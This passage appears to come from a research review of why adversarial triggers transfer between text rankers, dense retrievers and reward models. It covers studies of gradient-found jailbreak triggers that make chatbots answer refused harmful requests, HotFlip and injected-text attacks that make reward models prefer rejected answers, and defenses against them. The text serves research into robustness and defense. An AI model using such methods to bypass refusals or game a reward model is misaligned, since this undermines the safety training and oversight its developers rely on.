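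To isolate the effect of the scoring design, a tester could fine-tune three copies of one BERT checkpoint on the same MS MARCO examples, one each as a cross-encoder, a dense bi-encoder and a late-interaction model. Any difference beyond the seed baseline would then come from the design and its training objective.

### Features that two rankers might share

The best-supported explanation for transfer is that triggers contain words related to the query or its topic. About half the words in Wang and colleagues' query-specific promotion triggers came from the query, and related words raised documents' rankings on both BERT and monoT5. But finding such words in a successful trigger doesn't show that they caused its success.

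To measure how much they contribute, suppose a trigger consists of query-related words $a$ and other words $b$. Let $g$ be the average gain in the target's score compared with random strings, and fill the gaps with random words so that length and position stay fixed. Then

$$I = g(a,b) - g(a) - g(b)$$

is the part of the gain that needs both halves together. If $g(a)$ is nearly as large as $g(a,b)$, the trigger transferred through keyword stuffing. The calculation should use scores, because gains in rank don't add up in this way.

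Triggers may also transfer because they suggest relevance or importance. "Pertinent" and "significant" helped on ELECTRA and TAS-B, but Parry and colleagues compared them with controls such as "bar" and "baz", which differ from those words in almost every respect. Testing equally common adjectives with unrelated meanings, such as "wooden" or "northern", would show whether the meaning matters.

Rankers trained on MS MARCO could also share weaknesses because they learned from the same data. In the classifier study, which offers a test of the general idea, Yuan and colleagues derived one set of word replacements from six models' outputs and another only from how often words and labels occurred together in the training data. The data-derived replacements fooled the 63 models 39.6% of the time on news stories and 79.0% on film reviews, compared with 69.0% and 87.7% for the model-derived ones.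 Much of the shared weakness could therefore be found from the training data alone, though the news rates on BERT were only 19.7% and 33.0%.

The same explanation doesn't apply as simply to ranking triggers. The recurring promotion words that Wang and colleagues found weren't closely tied to the relevance labels, so "tornadoes" doesn't seem to have been a direct sign of a relevant passage, though a combination of words might be. Retraining the ranker without the passages and queries about natural disasters, then testing the same trigger again, would test whether those examples cause the trigger's effect rather than just measure an association. A second ranker, retrained after removing the same number of random examples, would serve as the control.

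Wang and colleagues also compared the same pretrained BERT after fine-tuning on two collections. Words about nature, religion, ethnicity and medicine recurred in the promotion triggers for both, which is consistent with the rankers having learned to favor these words in pretraining. But medical words were more common on MS MARCO, and words about religion and nature were slightly more common on ClueWeb09. Some of the queries also covered these topics, which could have influenced the triggers. Because the researchers searched for new triggers on each ranker, the overlap in topics doesn't show that a trigger found on one would work on the other. Testing several pretrained models with the same fine-tuning data would help separate the effects of pretraining from those of the collection and its queries.

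### The theory of fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes a more general reason for transfer. Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that a tiny change to the input can reverse. Models trained on similar data tend to learn the same fragile patterns, so a change that exploits them in one model should also work on another.

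In their definition, a feature $f$ of an input $x$ with label $y = \pm 1$ is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it stays useful after the worst change $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

For ranking, $x$ would be a query-document pair, $y$ would be whether the document is relevant, and the allowed changes would be a few added words that leave its relevance unchanged. The universal trigger from Wang and colleagues contains the word "Wikipedia". If encyclopedia articles are relevant more often than other pages, resembling one is a useful signal, and a single word might be enough to fake the resemblance. This explanation is a guess, but resemblance to an encyclopedia article is the kind of feature the theory describes.

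In the main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered each photograph very slightly so that a trained classifier gave it a wrong label, then trained a new classifier on the altered photographs with those wrong labels. To a person, the whole training set looked mislabelled. When the wrong labels were random, the new classifier still got 63.3% of ordinary test photographs right on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Normal training gave 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%. The tiny changes must therefore have contained information that predicts the true classes of normal photographs.

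Ilyas and colleagues then repeated the training with five network designs, using pictures altered to fool one of them, ResNet-50. This time, all the pictures from a class got the same wrong label. The designs that learnt most from these pictures were also fooled most often by pictures altered to fool ResNet-50. This supports the theory, but it is a correlation across only five designs.

A tester could run the same experiment on rankers by adding triggers to irrelevant passages, labeling those passages as relevant, training a new ranker on them, and testing it on ordinary queries. A universal trigger wouldn't work, because the new ranker could learn that the trigger's five words mean "relevant". The tester would need varied, query-specific triggers with the query words removed. If the new ranker then beat one trained with random words in place of the triggers, the triggers would contain signals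 useful for ranking.

The theory is consistent with some triggers failing to transfer. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who built altered pictures that didn't transfer between models. A new model trained on those pictures couldn't learn to classify normal ones. A trigger that fails to transfer may likewise exploit a quirk of one model. Transfer results alone are therefore a weak test of the theory, and the retraining experiment is more informative.

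Two later papers suggest that such features may be less strange than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many fragile image features are entangled with robust ones, and uses this to make altered images that transfer well. It also allows that some fragile features may be artifacts of the dataset. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) proposes that a nonsensical trigger works because the model represents it much like meaningful text, and reports finding triggers close to the text they were meant to imitate. On a dense bi-encoder, this is easy to check by listing the passages whose vectors are nearest the trigger's. If the nearest passages on two retrievers concern the same subject, transfer between those retrievers is less surprising.

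### Universal triggers that don't transfer

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found small changes that each made an image classifier mislabel most pictures and also worked very well on other networks. Wallace and Feng cited that result when they wrote that universal attacks often transfer. But image networks all receive the same grid of pixels, and a change can adjust every pixel slightly, while a text trigger must consist of a few whole tokens, which different models may not share.

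The strongest counter-evidence for text is in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024), which studied 20-token strings, found by gradient search, that make a chatbot answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Transfer was inconsistent across 13 open language models. Triggers found on Vicuna worked on Guanaco-7B, for instance, but triggers from all three groups of source models produced an average increase of zero in harmful requests answered by Llama2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B. Triggers also failed to transfer in either direction between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama2-Chat.

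Some of these triggers failed to transfer because they had little effect even on the model they were optimised on. Triggers optimised on Llama2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. When Meade and colleagues searched on both Llama2 models together, two of the three resulting triggers had no effect on either model. A single search can therefore mislead, so a ranking test should repeat the search several times and report every trigger.

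The target's training mattered more than its family. The six resistant models had learnt from preferences between safe and unsafe answers, while models that had only imitated good answers were much easier to attack, including with triggers from other models. One of the imitating models, which had learnt from Llama2-7B-Chat's responses, gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of requests without a trigger, but Meade and colleagues describe the imitating models in general as highly susceptible. A surrogate that agrees with its target on ordinary inputs may therefore still respond differently to triggers, which fits the weak link between top-ten overlap and transfer among cross-encoders.

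These results apply only partly to rankers. Chatbot developers train their models to refuse exactly the requests in the test, but most rankers have had no comparable training against triggers, so the total failure on Llama2 may overstate how badly ranking triggers transfer. The results for different sizes of monoT5 do look similarly irregular, though. For both chatbots and retrievers, attacks also transferred better to new inputs than to new models. Most triggers that worked on the susceptible chatbots also worked on new kinds of harmful request, and passages made for Contriever worked on new datasets but not on other retrievers.

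### The same attacks on retrievers, rerankers and reward models

If different scoring models share weaknesses, the same attack methods should work on all of them. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested this on a dense retriever, a pointwise reranker and a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers to guide the chatbot's training. They edited irrelevant passages until the passages ranked first, or rejected answers until the answers outscored the preferred one.

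The methods worked on all three models. HotFlip succeeded on 100% of passages for the retriever, 97.9% for the reranker and 95.3% of answers for the reward model. Random typing errors and word swaps, which need no gradients, succeeded at least 93% of the time on each. But the study tailored every edited text to the model under attack, often with dozens of changes. It didn't test any finished text on another model, so these rates aren't evidence of trigger transfer.

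The researchers then trained each model to resist particular attacks. The table shows the average number of steps HotFlip needed (more is better) and how often adding an unrelated sentence raised the score of a good passage or answer.

| Training | Retriever, steps | Reranker, steps | Reward model, steps | Retriever, sentence | Reranker, sentence | Reward model, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
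| No defence | 16.2 | 61.8 | 93.8 | 31.2% | 21.1% | 2.33% |
| Against HotFlip | 18.4 | 178 | 258 | 30.2% | 21.8% | 2.04% |
| Against injected text | 16.0 | 52.4 | 142 | 10.2% | 0.20% | 0.03% |
| Four methods combined | 24.2 | 151 | 272 | 10.4% | 0.32% | 0.03% |

Training against HotFlip barely reduced vulnerability to added sentences. Training against injected text nearly eliminated that vulnerability in the reranker but made the model slightly easier to attack with HotFlip. The two weaknesses seem largely separate in the reranker, so a ranker that resists added advertisements may still respond to a string of odd tokens. In the reward model, training against injected text reduced both weaknesses.

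That difference can't be attributed to the models' roles, because the models also had different training data and were built on different base models: BERT-base for the retriever, Qwen3-0.6B for the reranker and Llama-3.2-3B for the reward model. The training recipe carried over, but it was applied to each model separately. The combined version also did not reduce search quality, which rose from 57.0 to 57.7 on the retriever and from 61.5 to 62.4 on the reranker.

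In a separate check of three reward models, size didn't predict resistance to HotFlip, which succeeded on 86.3% of answers with the 1B model, 68.3% with the 3B and 88.0% with the 8B.

In one of the paper's examples, the query was "is caffeine an narcotic" and the passage was about trees. When a language model proposed plausible replacement words, the passages edited for the retriever and for the reranker both repeated "coffee". With HotFlip, the retriever's passage gained "starbucks", while the reranker's filled with fragments of Chinese and Russian, since BERT's English vocabulary has few whole words from either language. The coffee passages would probably transfer better than the HotFlip passages, whose added words differ, but nobody tested this by swapping the passages between the models.

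### Checking the causes of a failure

When a transferred trigger fails, the tester should search for a trigger directly on the target before concluding that transfer is the problem. If the direct search also fails, the target may be resistant, or the search may be too weak. Tamber and colleagues found that typing errors and word swaps beat their most strongly defended retriever only 9.3% of the time with a small search but 78.0% of the time with a larger one, so a weak search can make a vulnerable model look resistant. If the direct search succeeds, the target is vulnerable, but not to the transferred trigger.

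A trigger that uses words from one model's prompt may fail on other models because their prompts don't contain those words. To check this for monoT5, a tester could train a second copy with "Judgement:" in place of "Relevant:" in its prompt. If "relevant:" loses its effect on the second copy and "judgement:" gains one, the exact label is responsible. If both strings work on both copies, the colon or the general format is a better explanation.

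Token-level matching might make ColBERT ignore an added word, and here the score can be split to check. Let $O$ be the positions of the original words, $d_j$ their vectors before the edit and $d'_j$ the vectors afterwards. The change in score is

$$\sum_i\Big(\max_{j} q_i\cdot d'_j - \max_{j\in O} q_i\cdot d'_j\Big) + \sum_i\Big(\max_{j\in O} q_i\cdot d'_j - \max_{j\in O} q_i\cdot d_j\Big)$$

The first sum is what the added words contribute through their own matches, and it can't be negative. The second is their effect through the vectors of the surrounding words, and it can be positive or negative. If the first sum is zero, the trigger had no direct effect on ColBERT's matching, and any change in the score comes from its effect on the surrounding words.

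Position is easier to rule out as a cause. A trigger placed at the start to suit monoT5 may fail on ELECTRA only because of its position. Testing the trigger in both positions on both rankers separates the effect of position from that of the wording, provided the tester reports all four results.

The tester can detect over-fitting to the source's gradients by saving the string after each round of the search and measuring every saved version on the target. If the gain on the source keeps rising while the gain on the target levels off or falls, the later rounds were exploiting features specific to the source. Searching on several models at once should then help, as it did for Yuan and colleagues' classifiers, where text made to fool a small group transferred better than text made to fool one, although the benefit tailed off beyond six models. The tester can also search on a group of rankers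 that differ only in seed. If their shared triggers transfer much better than those from a single copy, random differences in training were a large part of the problem.
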